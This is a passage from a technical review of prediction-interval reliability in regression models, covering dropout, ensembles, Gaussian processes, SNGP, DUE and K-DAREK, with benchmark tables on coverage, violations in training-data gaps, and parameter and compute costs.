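Dewolf and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing two versions of dropout networks. One used only the spread of 50 random passes, while the other also predicted a noise variance for each input and added it to the spread. Both produced nominal 90% intervals, and the results are averages over 50 random splits, each with 20% of the data held out for testing.

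| Data set | Coverage, spread only | Width | Coverage, with noise | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Plant | 35% | 0.20 | 94% | 0.83 |
| Concrete strength | 58% | 0.53 | 94% | 1.21 |
| Crime rates | 55% | 0.66 | 93% | 1.68 |
| Robot arm (puma32H) | 67% | 0.53 | 95% | 1.05 |
| Pupils' achievement | 31% | 0.75 | 88% | 2.87 |

The two versions' predictions were almost equally accurate, with R² (the share of the variance of y that they explained) differing by no more than 0.004 on any of these data sets. The difference in coverage therefore comes almost entirely from the noise term. Over all ten data sets in the study, average coverage was 62% without the noise term and 94% with it.

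Deep ensembles of five members that each predicted the noise also averaged 94%. On the Power Plant data, they covered 94% of observations at a nominal 90%. Kompa and colleagues tested an ensemble of 40 members without a noise output on the same data, and it covered 40% at a nominal 95%. Adding members improves the estimate of the spread between their predictions, but it does not account for noise that the members leave out.

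Dewolf and colleagues compared four classes of method: Bayesian methods such as Gaussian processes, ensembles, networks that output interval limits directly, and conformal prediction. They also applied conformal calibration to the first three. The table shows the effect of this calibration on the Power Plant data. The calibrated models had half as much training data because the other half was used for calibration.

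| Method | Coverage before | Width before | Coverage after | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, spread only | 35.2% | 0.20 | 90.1% | 0.76 |
| Dropout with predicted noise | 93.9% | 0.83 | 90.1% | 0.74 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.0% | 0.82 | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Gaussian process | 91.6% | 0.76 | 90.2% | 0.74 |
| Quantile regression network | 91.9% | 0.78 | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Random forest | – | – | 90.1% | 0.66 |

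Before calibration, violation rates ranged from 6% to 65%. After calibration, the networks and the Gaussian process had almost the same coverage, and their bounds differed in width by less than 4%. So on this data set, the large differences in violation rate had little to do with how well the models could predict.

Every calibrated method had average coverage between 89% and 91.3% on every data set, except the calibrated Gaussian process on ship propulsion data, which covered only 85.9%. This is more than ten standard errors below the guaranteed 90%, so the likely cause is a numerical or programming problem.

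### More recent evidence

Later work on much larger data sets supports the distinction between spread and noise. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, estimated how much plant material stands in forests. NASA's GEDI instrument measures this with a laser from orbit, but only at scattered points, so the models fill in the gaps from satellite images. Young and Keshav kept training areas away from test areas so that neighbouring measurements could not make the task too easy.

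The table gives their results for the Guaviare region of Colombia, averaged over ten runs. Each interval extends one, two or three predicted standard deviations on either side of the prediction, on a logarithmic scale. The *attentive neural process* is a neural network that takes nearby laser measurements as extra inputs and outputs a mean and a variance.

| Method | Source of sigma | R² | Within 1 sigma | Within 2 sigma | Within 3 sigma |
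|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Spread of the trees | 0.72 | 19% | 40% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread of 100 passes | 0.74 | 26% | 53% | 73% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Predicted quantiles | 0.74 | 65% | 90% | 96% |
| Attentive neural process | Predicted variance | 0.75 | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| Nominal level | – | – | 68.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |

All four methods were about equally accurate, but the random forest's 3-sigma intervals missed 40% of the measurements. In four other regions, from Maine to Hokkaido, the random forest's intervals missed 31% to 45%, dropout's 29% to 38%, and the neural process's less than 2%. This comparison is less controlled than the one between two versions of the same dropout network, because the neural process also has a different architecture and additional inputs. But XGBoost has neither that architecture nor those inputs, and its intervals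 were still far better than those based on spread.

The spread of the trees' predictions in a random forest can also reflect some of the noise. Young and Keshav tried 60 combinations of tree depth and number of trees. With trees of moderate depth, the errors were typically four to five times as large as expected from sigma. With 1,000 very deep trees, they were only 1.65 times as large. A deep tree can base a prediction on one or two noisy measurements, which is probably why the predictions of deep trees differ more from each other. The coverage reported for a random forest can therefore vary greatly with the depth and number of its trees.

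Predicting the noise does not guarantee good coverage, especially with little training data. Dewolf and colleagues saw some sign of this in 2021 on their smallest data set, which had 135 cases. Deep ensembles covered 88% and dropout with predicted noise covered 87%. The shortfall was much larger in the tests by Zhan and colleagues, where deep ensembles trained on 50 points covered only 58% at the same nominal level, probably because overfitted networks predict too little noise.

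### Gaussian processes and rare large errors

Gaussian processes avoid the missing-noise problem if the researcher uses the variance for y, but they can fail in another way. In *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2011) first tested Gaussian processes on data that fit the model's assumptions. They generated 100 artificial data sets from a Gaussian process with five inputs and gave the model the correct kernel, hyperparameters and noise level. At nominal violation rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, the measured rates were 10.01%, 4.95% and 0.99%.

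This agreement mainly confirms that the overall variance was correct, because the model predicted almost nothing from the inputs. Each input ranged from −10 to 10 and the length-scale was 1, so 1,000 training points were far too sparse to reveal much about f. The 95% intervals had a median width of 3.94, the same as a constant interval based on the overall variance of y (2 × 1.96 × √1.01).

On three real data sets, Papadopoulos and colleagues fitted the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood and tried the squared exponential kernel and two versions of the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. The table gives the range of violation rates across the three kernels.

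| Data set | Nominal 10% | Nominal 5% | Nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 7.7–10.3% | 4.9–6.7% | 2.6–3.0% |
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 9.0–9.4% | 6.1–6.5% | 2.8–2.9% |
| Computer activity | 9.6–10.2% | 5.8–6.5% | 2.1–2.4% |

The 90% intervals were about right or slightly too wide, but the 99% intervals failed two to three times as often as they should, as expected if large errors are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying sigma by a constant cannot correct this, because the 99% intervals need to be wider and the 90% intervals do not. Changing the kernel made little difference at the 99% level, which suggests that the assumption of Gaussian noise matters more than an incorrect prior, the cause given by Papadopoulos and colleagues, though the prior may be part of the problem.

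On the computer data, a conformal nearest-neighbour method gave 90% intervals only 3% wider than those of the Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel. Its 99% intervals were 34% wider, and their violation rate was about right at 0.97%, while the Gaussian process's was too high at 2.38%. A comparison at 90% alone would have found little difference between the two methods. The 3-sigma intervals popular in engineering extend even further into the tails than 99% intervals.

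### K-DAREK's six real data sets

Ataei and colleagues compared K-DAREK with Gaussian processes, ensembles, DUE and SNGP on six real data sets, using 3-sigma intervals. They trained each model 20 times on the first two inputs and 20 times on all continuous inputs. The table gives the range over the six data sets. The typical error is in standard deviations of y, so a model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1.

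| Model | Violations, two inputs | Violations, all inputs | Typical error, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.05–0.87% | 0.05–1.66% | 0.25–0.83 |
| Ensemble of five spline networks | 28–45% | 4–21% | 0.34–2.20 |
| DUE | 16–37% | 24–52% | 0.24–0.82 |
| SNGP | 63–95% | 1–65% | 0.96–1.00 |
| K-DAREK, two layers | 0% | 0–0.75% | 0.27–0.91 |
| K-DAREK, three layers | 0% | 0% | 0.51–0.92 |

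At face value, K-DAREK is the most reliable model, with the Gaussian process close behind. The other three appear to fail far more often than the 0.27% expected of 3-sigma intervals, but these failures have several different causes.

DUE's intervals seem to leave out the noise. On the Power Plant data with all inputs, DUE and the Gaussian process had almost the same typical error (0.24 and 0.25), but their violation rates were 32% and 0.68%. If the errors are Gaussian, these rates imply a sigma of about 0.08 for DUE and 0.23 for the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's sigma is close to its typical error, as it should be if it includes noise. DUE's sigma accounts for only about a ninth of its error variance. Including noise with a standard deviation of 0.23 in DUE's intervals would lower its violation rate to roughly the nominal 0.27%. The ensemble's results with two inputs fit the same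 explanation, with an implied sigma of 0.10 and a typical error of 0.29.

SNGP's typical error was between 0.96 and 1.00 on every data set, so it had learned almost nothing from the inputs. On the Power Plant data, the Gaussian process's error was a quarter as large. Something went wrong in SNGP's training, so its violation rates, which ranged from 1% to 95%, are weak evidence about the bounds of a properly trained SNGP.

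A violation rate can be misleading by itself, as the ensemble's results show. On the red wine data, the ensemble's violation rate fell from 43% with two inputs to 11% with all inputs, but its typical error rose from 0.89 to 2.20, more than twice that of a model that always predicts the average. The intervals failed less often because the members' predictions differed so much that the intervals became extremely wide. The violation rate and the typical error moved in opposite directions on five of the six data sets.

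K-DAREK's lead over the Gaussian process is small in absolute terms. On the concrete data, for example, the Gaussian process had a violation rate of 0.05%. If each test set held 20% of the data, that is two violations in about 4,100 checks, compared with about 11 expected from a correct 3-sigma interval. On the other five data sets, the Gaussian process's rate was two to six times the nominal rate, which is consistent with the excess of large errors that Papadopoulos and colleagues found.

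Ataei and colleagues do not report widths for these data sets, so the results do not show whether K-DAREK's bounds are useful. The bounds may be very wide, because noise can greatly inflate K-DAREK's estimated Lipschitz constant. Suppose that two wines differ by only 0.1 in a single standardized input but by one standard deviation in quality. The estimated constant is then at least 10, and at a distance of 1 from the nearest knot, K-DAREK's half-width is at least 10 standard deviations. Few wines are more than three standard deviations from the average quality, so an interval that always spanned the training data's range of quality scores would be much narrower and would also almost never fail.

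Worst-case bounds also failed sometimes. The bounds from a one-layer version of DAREK missed 25% of the red wine scores when the model used all the inputs. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the two-layer K-DAREK, with a typical error of 0.79 against 0.88, so its bounds must have been much narrower.

### Differences that belong to the models

Once every interval includes noise, model families differ mainly in interval width. In the tests by Dewolf and colleagues, the Gaussian process had a coverage of 89% on the puma32H data, close to the nominal 90%. But its intervals were three times as wide as those of the deep ensemble (3.06 against 1.03), because it explained only 13% of the variance of y and the ensemble explained 93%. A comparison of violation rates alone would have made the Gaussian process look like the better model. It probably did poorly because the data have 32 inputs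 and a standard kernel with a single length-scale cannot ignore the irrelevant ones.

On the ship propulsion data, the Gaussian process's predictions were almost perfect, and its calibrated intervals were narrower, at 0.29 compared with 0.33 to 0.37 for most networks and 1.51 for the deep ensemble. The exact width ratios are uncertain because the Gaussian process's coverage was a few percentage points too low.

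Many Gaussian processes and neural networks also fail because they assume Gaussian noise. Dewolf and colleagues tested models on the number of comments on Facebook posts, where most values are small and a few are extremely large. Deep ensembles and dropout networks with predicted noise covered 96% to 97% of these observations at a nominal 90%, but their intervals were about a hundred times wider than those of other methods, so the paper's tables omit their widths. An approximate Gaussian process covered 98%, with intervals three times as wide as a constant 90% interval. Conformalized quantile regression, which does not assume Gaussian noise, covered 90% with intervals a third as wide as the constant one.

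The results of Kompa and colleagues also look different when the models are compared at equal coverage. The table shows their interval widths rescaled to 95% coverage, assuming Gaussian errors.

| Data set | Gaussian process | Ensemble of 40 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| Concrete strength | 1.84 | 1.15 |
| Power Plant | 0.93 | 0.93 |
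| Ship propulsion | 0.19 | 0.92 |

By this estimate, the ensemble would have had narrower intervals on seven of the nine data sets, although its original intervals failed more often on all nine. The calculation is rough and probably favors the ensemble. Where the original coverage was only 40% or 60%, it extrapolates far into the tails, where large errors are often more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

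More recent comparisons of model families often use scores that combine accuracy with the width of the bounds. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that stack several Gaussian processes in layers. On the protein data, its new training method reduced the typical error from 0.764 to 0.716 and the negative log-likelihood from 1.149 to 1.086 (lower is better for both). A model with Gaussian errors and the correct constant variance has a negative log-likelihood of log(error) + 1.419, which gives 1.150 and 1.085 for these two errors. More accurate predictions are therefore enough to explain the whole improvement in likelihood, and the two methods' violation rates may be the same.

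Even when coverage is equal, a difference in width may come from the implementation rather than the model family. On the concrete data, the Gaussian process of Kompa and colleagues had a rescaled width of 1.84, while the one Dewolf and colleagues trained with the same type of kernel had a width of 1.24 by the same calculation, a difference of almost 50%. After calibration, Dewolf and colleagues' Gaussian process, deep ensemble and dropout networks had widths between 1.23 and 1.35 on these data, a difference of only about 10%.

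## Do the bounds hold where training data are missing?

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section drew their test cases at random from the same data as the training cases. Such tests are a poor check on the bounds where training data are missing, because a region without training cases usually has almost no test cases either. Suppose that none of 1,000 training cases falls in a region that a researcher chose in advance. By the rule of three, the region probably holds no more than 0.3% of the population. Even if every interval there failed, this would add at most 0.3 percentage points to the overall violation rate, but a user who needs predictions only in that region would get a failed interval every time.

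Tuning and calibration do not help where training data are missing. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that a developer can adjust a network's noise variance until the intervals have the right coverage on held-out data, so good coverage on a test set that resembles the training set is unsurprising. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 where there are data and 5 in a gap, intervals that contain 95% of observations where there are data will, at the same width, contain only about 30% in the gap. Split conformal prediction has the same weakness when no calibration cases come from the gap.

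### Test sets from the middle of the data

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned standard data sets into tests of this problem. For each input variable, they sorted the cases by that variable, kept the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. This gives one *gap split* per input variable.

One study compared ordinary networks, mean-field variational inference and the *linearised Laplace approximation*. The Laplace method trains a network as usual, then treats its output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. The resulting variance includes correlations between weights. On random splits, variational inference and the Laplace method did best. On the gap splits of the energy and ship propulsion data, which leave a range of input values out of training, the ordinary networks' average log-likelihood was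 dozens or hundreds of units below that of the Laplace method, and variational inference did about as badly.

With Gaussian predictions, an error of r sigmas lowers the log-likelihood by r²/2, so an error of 10 sigmas lowers it by 50 units. Some 3-sigma intervals must therefore have missed the true value by a wide margin. The average loss doesn't show how many did, since a few enormous errors could account for it.

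On the power plant, protein and wine data, ordinary networks were competitive even on the gap splits. One possible reason is that a gap in an input with little effect on the output requires no extra uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) therefore makes gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the output, such as the amount of cement in concrete. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) uses a milder test that removes only the middle 10%.

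More recent tests use scores that do not measure coverage. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) uses gap splits of eight data sets. It measures how well the predicted standard deviation separates ordinary test cases from gap cases with large errors, and how strongly it correlates with error size. Dividing every standard deviation by 1,000 would change neither score, so a method could score very well even if its intervals almost never contained the true value. *SPARC* (2026), a study of materials discovery, tests predictions outside the measured range and divides the average standard deviation there by the average inside it. A ratio of 2 is large enough if the errors also double, but too small if they grow tenfold.

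*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DUE, includes a medical task that is closer to a practical decision. The models predicted how much a treatment would help each person, on data with deliberately shifted inputs, and passed the most uncertain half of the cases to an imaginary expert. DUE's error on the remaining cases was 1.05, compared with 1.63 when the cases to pass on were chosen at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the error was 1.19, compared with 1.74 for random selection. Both models therefore ranked the cases usefully, but a model can do this even if its bounds have the wrong width.

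None of these scores is a violation rate. A tester could easily report the violation rate and average width separately for test cases in the gap and for ordinary ones.

### How each model fills a gap

A Gaussian process's predictive variance returns to its prior value in a training-data gap only if the gap is wide compared with the length-scale. The table gives the 3-sigma half-width for f(x) at the centre of a gap of width 6, with one noise-free measurement at each edge and an amplitude of 1.

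| Length-scale | Half-width at the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 0.52 |

Developers fit the length-scale to data from outside the gap, so the interval is reliable only if the underlying function varies in much the same way inside the gap as outside it.

Mean-field variational inference can make a wider interval in the gap impossible. Foong and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. The output is a weighted sum of the units φᵢ(x) plus a constant b. If the weights wᵢ are independent and the units themselves are fixed,

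variance = Σ Var(wᵢ) · φᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

Each φᵢ(x)² is convex, so their sum is convex too. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both edges of a gap, it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere inside, however wide the gap is. In an experiment where the units were random as well, the variance had the same convex shape. Correlated weights avoid the problem because changes in several weights can cancel near the data and still add up in the gap.

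The members of an ensemble may agree by accident in a gap in the training data, since training does nothing to keep their predictions apart there. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained ten networks on three tight clusters of points and found that the uncertainty collapsed between the clusters. They then gave each of ten predictors its own fixed random function, which training should cancel out only near the data. The uncertainty still collapsed when these functions were ordinary random networks, but not when they were sums of random cosine waves. But the test favoured the cosine waves, because they approximate a Gaussian process with the same type of kernel as the one that generated the true function.

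SNGP and DUE have a Gaussian process as their last layer, so their bounds in a gap depend on where the network places the gap in its feature space. Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain that ordinary training encourages feature collapse because the log marginal likelihood contains the term −½ log |K + σ_n² I|, which increases as the features of the training inputs move closer together. In an example with two noise-free training points, both with y = 1, and a kernel amplitude of 1, the log marginal likelihood is −0.52, leaving out the constant, when the kernel value between the points is 0.5. If the network moves their features together until the kernel value is 0.99, it rises to 1.46, although the predictions at these two points are no better. A network that compresses the training inputs in this way may place inputs from the gap on top of them. In a two-dimensional example, an unconstrained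 network flattened the plane into a line and placed an unrelated point among the training data.

Spectral normalization counteracts this by guaranteeing a minimum distance between the features of different inputs, relative to the distance between the inputs, but the guarantee weakens with depth. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), the minimum ratios of output distance to input distance multiply from block to block. A residual block with a limit of 0.95 could shrink distances to 0.05 times their original size, so four such blocks could shrink them to 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006 times. Different inputs can therefore still have nearly identical features, although the features cannot coincide exactly.

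### Distance-awareness

Uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data is called *distance-aware*, but definitions of the distance differ. Liu and colleagues use the average distance to the training inputs, and Ataei and colleagues use the distance to the nearest input.

Defining distance from the training data by the nearest point or by the average gives different results in a gap. Suppose half of the training inputs are at −5 and half at 5. The distance to the nearest input is 5 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 5, but the average distance is 5 at both places and everywhere in between. Taken literally, the average-distance definition would require the same uncertainty in the middle of the gap as at the data. Liu and colleagues give the Gaussian process as an example of a distance-aware model, but its variance rises in such a gap, so the nearest-point definition describes it better.

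To measure the property, Ataei and colleagues use *sampled distance-awareness* (SDA). At each test input x, they check whether the half-width u increases in the direction away from the nearest training input τ:

SDA = share of test inputs with ∇u(x) · (x − τ) ≥ 0

Here ∇u(x) is the gradient of u, which points in the direction where the half-width increases fastest.

Distance-awareness is neither sufficient nor necessary for coverage. A half-width of one millionth of the distance to the nearest training point has an SDA of 100%, but the interval will almost never contain the true value. Conversely, if f and the prediction both stay between −10 and 10, a half-width of 1,000 − distance shrinks with distance from the data, yet the interval always contains f at distances up to 900. Liu and colleagues argue that distance-awareness is necessary for the best worst-case score, but their argument is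 about classification, where a model with no information can give every class the same probability. In regression with no limit on f, the equivalent would be an infinitely wide interval.

A constant half-width also has an SDA of 100%, because a gradient of zero passes the check. This may explain one result from Ataei and colleagues' tests on images of faces, which they reduced to between 2 and 200 inputs. An approximate Gaussian process scored 100% with 5 or more inputs, but its prediction error did not change over that range, so it had probably learned nothing and its uncertainty may have been flat. K-DAREK's SDA rose from 73% to 98% as the number of inputs grew, while an ensemble's stayed between 53% and 59%, little better than chance.

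### The hidden-bump experiment

Ataei and colleagues also counted violations in a gap. They added a bump to five base functions g:

f(x) = g(x) + 10 · exp(−x²/8)

The models were trained on 50 points with x between −7.5 and −3 or between 3 and 7.5. Their bounds were then tested from −3 to 3, and each test was repeated ten times. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, gives half the range of f from −7.5 to 7.5. This is the half-width of a constant interval that always contains f.

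| g(x) | SNGP violations | DUE violations | Gaussian process violations | K-DAREK violations | Gaussian process half-width | K-DAREK half-width | Half the range of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| x/2 | 79% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0.61 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| (x/2)² | 64% | 54% | 0% | 0% | 2.45 | 30.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 sin(x) | 72% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 2.29 | 36.8 | 7.1 |
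| 5 tanh(x/2) | 73% | 75% | 7.5% | 0% | 0.65 | 15.3 | 8.1 |

K-DAREK had no violations, but its bounds in the gap were wider on average than the constant interval in all five cases. For the quadratic function, they were seven times as wide.

The Gaussian process's results are harder to understand because, for g = 0 and g = x/2, Ataei and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that none of the models recovered the bump. The bump's average height in the gap is 7.2. With g = 0, intervals with an average half-width of 0.57 always contained f, so the predictions must have followed the bump to within 0.57 on average. The statement was about a plot of the quadratic case, where the conflict is smaller. There, a flat prediction at the height of f at the edges would be wrong by 2.5 on average, about the same as the half-width.

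If the table is right, the likely explanation is that the bump was not really hidden. It is still 3.2 high at x = ±3, so the training data include its shoulders. It also has exactly the shape of a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 2, and the Gaussian process used this type of kernel. Suppose that g = 0, the fitted length-scale is also 2 and there is no noise. The formula for the prediction at the centre then simplifies to

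prediction = 10 · (1 − variance / σ_f²)

With an amplitude σ_f of 5 and a 3-sigma half-width of 1, the prediction is only 0.04 below the true value of 10. A narrow interval can therefore be valid because the function suits the kernel well.

SNGP's intervals were much wider than the Gaussian process's for g = 0, with an average half-width of 2.9, but failed at 79% of the points. DUE's had a half-width of 0.34 and failed at 98%. If both models had predicted a constant 3.2 across the gap, intervals of these widths would have failed at about 66% and 95% of the points. So both models probably missed most of the bump, and their intervals were too narrow to cover it.

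K-DAREK also benefited from the visible shoulders, because it estimates the Lipschitz constant from the training data. For g = 0, the steepest slope outside the gap is 2.4, compared with a true maximum of 3.0. A narrower bump, such as 10 · exp(−2x²), would have a height of less than one millionth at the edges of the gap. The estimated constant would then be nearly zero, and both K-DAREK and the Gaussian process would miss the bump.

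### A thousand and a million training points

More data outside a gap can make the intervals inside it worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP and DUE on 1,000 points and again on 1,000,000 from the same source, with no data between −3 and 3. SNGP's intervals in the gap were wide with 1,000 points, but with 1,000,000 they were as narrow as those among the data. Ataei and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models, using an approximate Gaussian process for the large data set. Only SNGP's uncertainty shrank to almost nothing in the gap.

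SNGP's function intervals narrow as training data are added, even where data are missing, because the model uses a fixed number of random features. Once the data determine all of the features' weights, the standard deviation falls everywhere in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training points, so a thousand times as much data makes the intervals about 32 times narrower.

DUE's intervals in the gap stayed wide at both sizes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested an ensemble of ten networks, whose uncertainty did not return to any prior variance but did not vanish completely with 1,000,000 points. Both experiments show only how wide the intervals were, not how often they contained f. In the hidden-bump test, DUE's half-width was only 0.34, so wide intervals in one gap are weak evidence that they will be wide in another.

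## What do parameter counts reveal about efficiency?

An exact Gaussian process has only a handful of learnable parameters, far fewer than any of the networks, but it would have needed too much computation with a million training points, so Ataei and colleagues had to use an approximation. A parameter count leaves out most of what an exact Gaussian process has to store, which is the training data and numbers calculated from it.

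### What the count includes

The table lists what each kind of model learns and what else it needs to give a bound. P is the number of parameters in one network.

| Model | Learnable parameters | Other stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | A few hyperparameters | All N training points, and usually an N × N matrix |
| Ensemble of M networks | M × P | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | P | None |
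| Mean-field variational inference | 2 × P | None |
| SNGP | Network weights and last-layer weights | Random frequencies and a covariance matrix for the last layer |
| K-DAREK | Network weights and spline coefficients | Knots, their features and the errors at the knots |

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that an ensemble of M models must store M complete sets of parameters and takes M times as long to train, while dropout needs only one set. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that this overhead can be prohibitive when a single training run already takes a lot of compute.

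If an exact Gaussian process is trained on 1,000 points with one input each, the inputs and outputs take 8 KB in single precision (2,000 numbers at 4 bytes each). To calculate the variance, software usually computes a triangular factor of the matrix K + σ_n² I once and reuses it for every prediction. This factor takes 4 MB when stored as a full 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Ataei and colleagues list a memory use of 0.07 KB for a model of this size because they count only the parameters. The triangular factor takes more than 50,000 times as much memory.

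The prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, so it needs only 1,000 weights and the training inputs. Only the error bound needs the matrix's million numbers. A developer could discard the matrix and recompute it from the 8 KB of data when necessary, but this would make predictions much slower. With 10,000 training points the matrix takes 400 MB, and with a million it takes 4 TB.

K-DAREK also has to store data to compute its bound. In one test, its smallest version had one input variable, nine knots and five features, and had to store nine inputs, 45 feature values and nine errors. That makes 63 stored numbers, compared with 45 learnable parameters.

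The same model can have different parameter counts, depending on how its parameters are stored. Ataei and colleagues list 200 parameters for an approximate Gaussian process with 13 inducing points. This matches the sum of 13 locations, 13 means, 169 entries of a 13 × 13 covariance matrix and five hyperparameters. But a covariance matrix is symmetric, so only 91 of its entries can vary independently. If the software stored only those, the count would be 122.

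### Training and prediction costs

Ataei and colleagues also compare how the models' computation grows. The formulas below omit constant factors and use L for the number of layers, h for the number of units per layer, m for the number of knots per spline, d for the number of inputs and q for the number of features.

| Model | Cost of one prediction with its bound |
|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | N² |
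| Ensemble of M networks | M · L · h² |
| DAREK | L · h · log₂ m + L · h² |
| K-DAREK | (d + q) · log₂ m + L · h² + q · m |

The logarithms come from searching for the knots on either side of a value, which takes about log₂ m steps. K-DAREK has a separate dense network for each input, so its second term should probably be d · L · h².

Training an exact Gaussian process on N data points takes time proportional to N³ for each set of hyperparameters tried. Doubling the data multiplies the training time by eight and the prediction time by four. For an ensemble of M networks, Pearce and colleagues give a training time proportional to M · N, so doubling the data only doubles it. The amount of training data doesn't affect a trained network's prediction time.

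These formulas describe growth well but are a poor guide to actual times. With 1,000 training points, they give a million units of work for the Gaussian process and about 240 for a K-DAREK with one input, one dense layer, ten units, ten features and ten knots. That is a ratio of roughly 4,000, but when Ataei and colleagues timed these two models, the Gaussian process took only about four times as long (912 milliseconds against 220). Computers are very efficient at large matrix operations, while K-DAREK's software searched for knots one spline at a time.

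Ataei and colleagues say that parallel processing can reduce K-DAREK's time from 220 milliseconds to 23. The 23-millisecond figure may not be comparable with the others, which measure processor time summed over all cores, because dividing the same work among several cores shortens the wait without reducing that sum.

In a separate timing test, K-DAREK used clearly less processor time than the exact Gaussian process and a ten-member ensemble on data sets of more than about 300 points. SNGP was faster than all three.

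### Small networks on 50 training points

Ataei and colleagues present K-DAREK as achieving few violations with few parameters. Their main evidence is a test on f(x) = 10 cos(x) with 50 training points, repeated ten times. They ran the spline models with and without *extended knots*, extra knots beyond each end of the data that improve the fit near the edges. The typical error is again the square root of the average squared error.

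| Model | Learnable parameters | Violations | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 734 | 0% | 0.74 |
| SNGP | 726 | 1.26% | 0.63 |
| Ensemble of ten spline networks | 700 | 4.31% | 1.29 |
| Gaussian process | not given | 0% | 0.41 |
| DAREK | 70 | 8.48% | 0.89 |
| K-DAREK | 45 | 0.27% | 1.47 |
| Ensemble, extended knots | 1,320 | 0.36% | 0.41 |
| DAREK, extended knots | 132 | 1.38% | 0.32 |
| K-DAREK, extended knots | 76 | 0% | 0.24 |

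Ataei and colleagues write that the 45-parameter K-DAREK had zero violations, but their table lists a rate of 0.27% for it, and only the 76-parameter version had none. The 45-parameter version also had the largest typical error of all the models. The 76-parameter version is more impressive because it had the smallest error, and only the 45-parameter version, the 70-parameter DAREK and perhaps the Gaussian process had fewer parameters.

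The results table gives no parameter count for the Gaussian process, which makes K-DAREK's advantage look larger than it is. The Gaussian process used only nine of the 50 training points. If it had five hyperparameters, as in a later test, it needed only 23 numbers (nine inputs, nine outputs and the five hyperparameters), from which software can calculate everything else. That is about half as many as K-DAREK's 45 parameters. The Gaussian process had no violations, and its typical error was less than a third of K-DAREK's.

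Ataei and colleagues do not report the widths of the bounds in this test, but the 76-parameter version seems to be the full K-DAREK from their ablation study, since the typical errors are identical. In that study, its bounds had an average half-width of 10.1, slightly more than that of the constant bound 0 ± 10.

### Two hundred parameters per network

In a second test, Ataei and colleagues gave every model except the exact Gaussian process about 200 learnable parameters. The models learned cos(x) from 1,000 training points. The results are averages over ten runs, and the last row adds the constant bound 0 ± 1.

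| Model | Parameters | Violations | Average half-width | Typical error | Memory (KB) | Training (s) | Prediction (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 5 | 36.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 115 | 912 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 200 | 0% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 137 | 72 |
| DUE | 204 | 0% | 1.52 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 186 | 63 |
| SNGP | 201 | 3.7% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 7.05 | 44 | 11 |
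| Ensemble of three spline networks | 216 | 2.8% | 0.89 | 0.31 | 13.36 | 130 | 68 |
| DAREK | 200 | 0.1% | 4.09 | 0.09 | 5.39 | 80 | 144 |
| K-DAREK | 200 | 0% | 2.07 | 0.03 | 5.53 | 92 | 220 |
| Constant bound 0 ± 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.71 | – | – | – |

K-DAREK made the most accurate predictions, but its bounds were about 65 times as wide as its typical error. The constant bound, which needs no parameters or training, was narrower than those of K-DAREK, DUE and DAREK. Of the models with no violations, only the approximate Gaussian process had bounds narrower than the constant one.

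Even among the models with about 200 parameters, memory use differed by a factor of 16, training time by a factor of four and prediction time by a factor of 20. Ataei and colleagues say the memory column gives the memory that the parameters require, but 200 numbers take only 0.8 KB in single precision. K-DAREK's 5.53 KB must therefore include about 1,200 other numbers. The Gaussian process's 0.07 KB leaves out even its training data, so the column does not measure the same thing for both models.

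The parameter limit also affected the ensemble more than the others, because its three members had to split the parameters and got only 72 each. Ataei and colleagues attribute the ensemble's large typical error to this restriction. They also describe K-DAREK as about four times faster than an ensemble, but in this test it trained only 1.4 times as fast as the ensemble and took three times as long to make predictions. A comparison with an ensemble depends heavily on the number of members, which was ten in the first test and three here.

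### Checking widths against errors

A reader can test whether such results are consistent, even without the individual predictions. If there are no violations, the absolute error at every test point is at most the half-width there. Squaring both sides, averaging over the test points and taking the square root gives

root-mean-square error ≤ root-mean-square half-width

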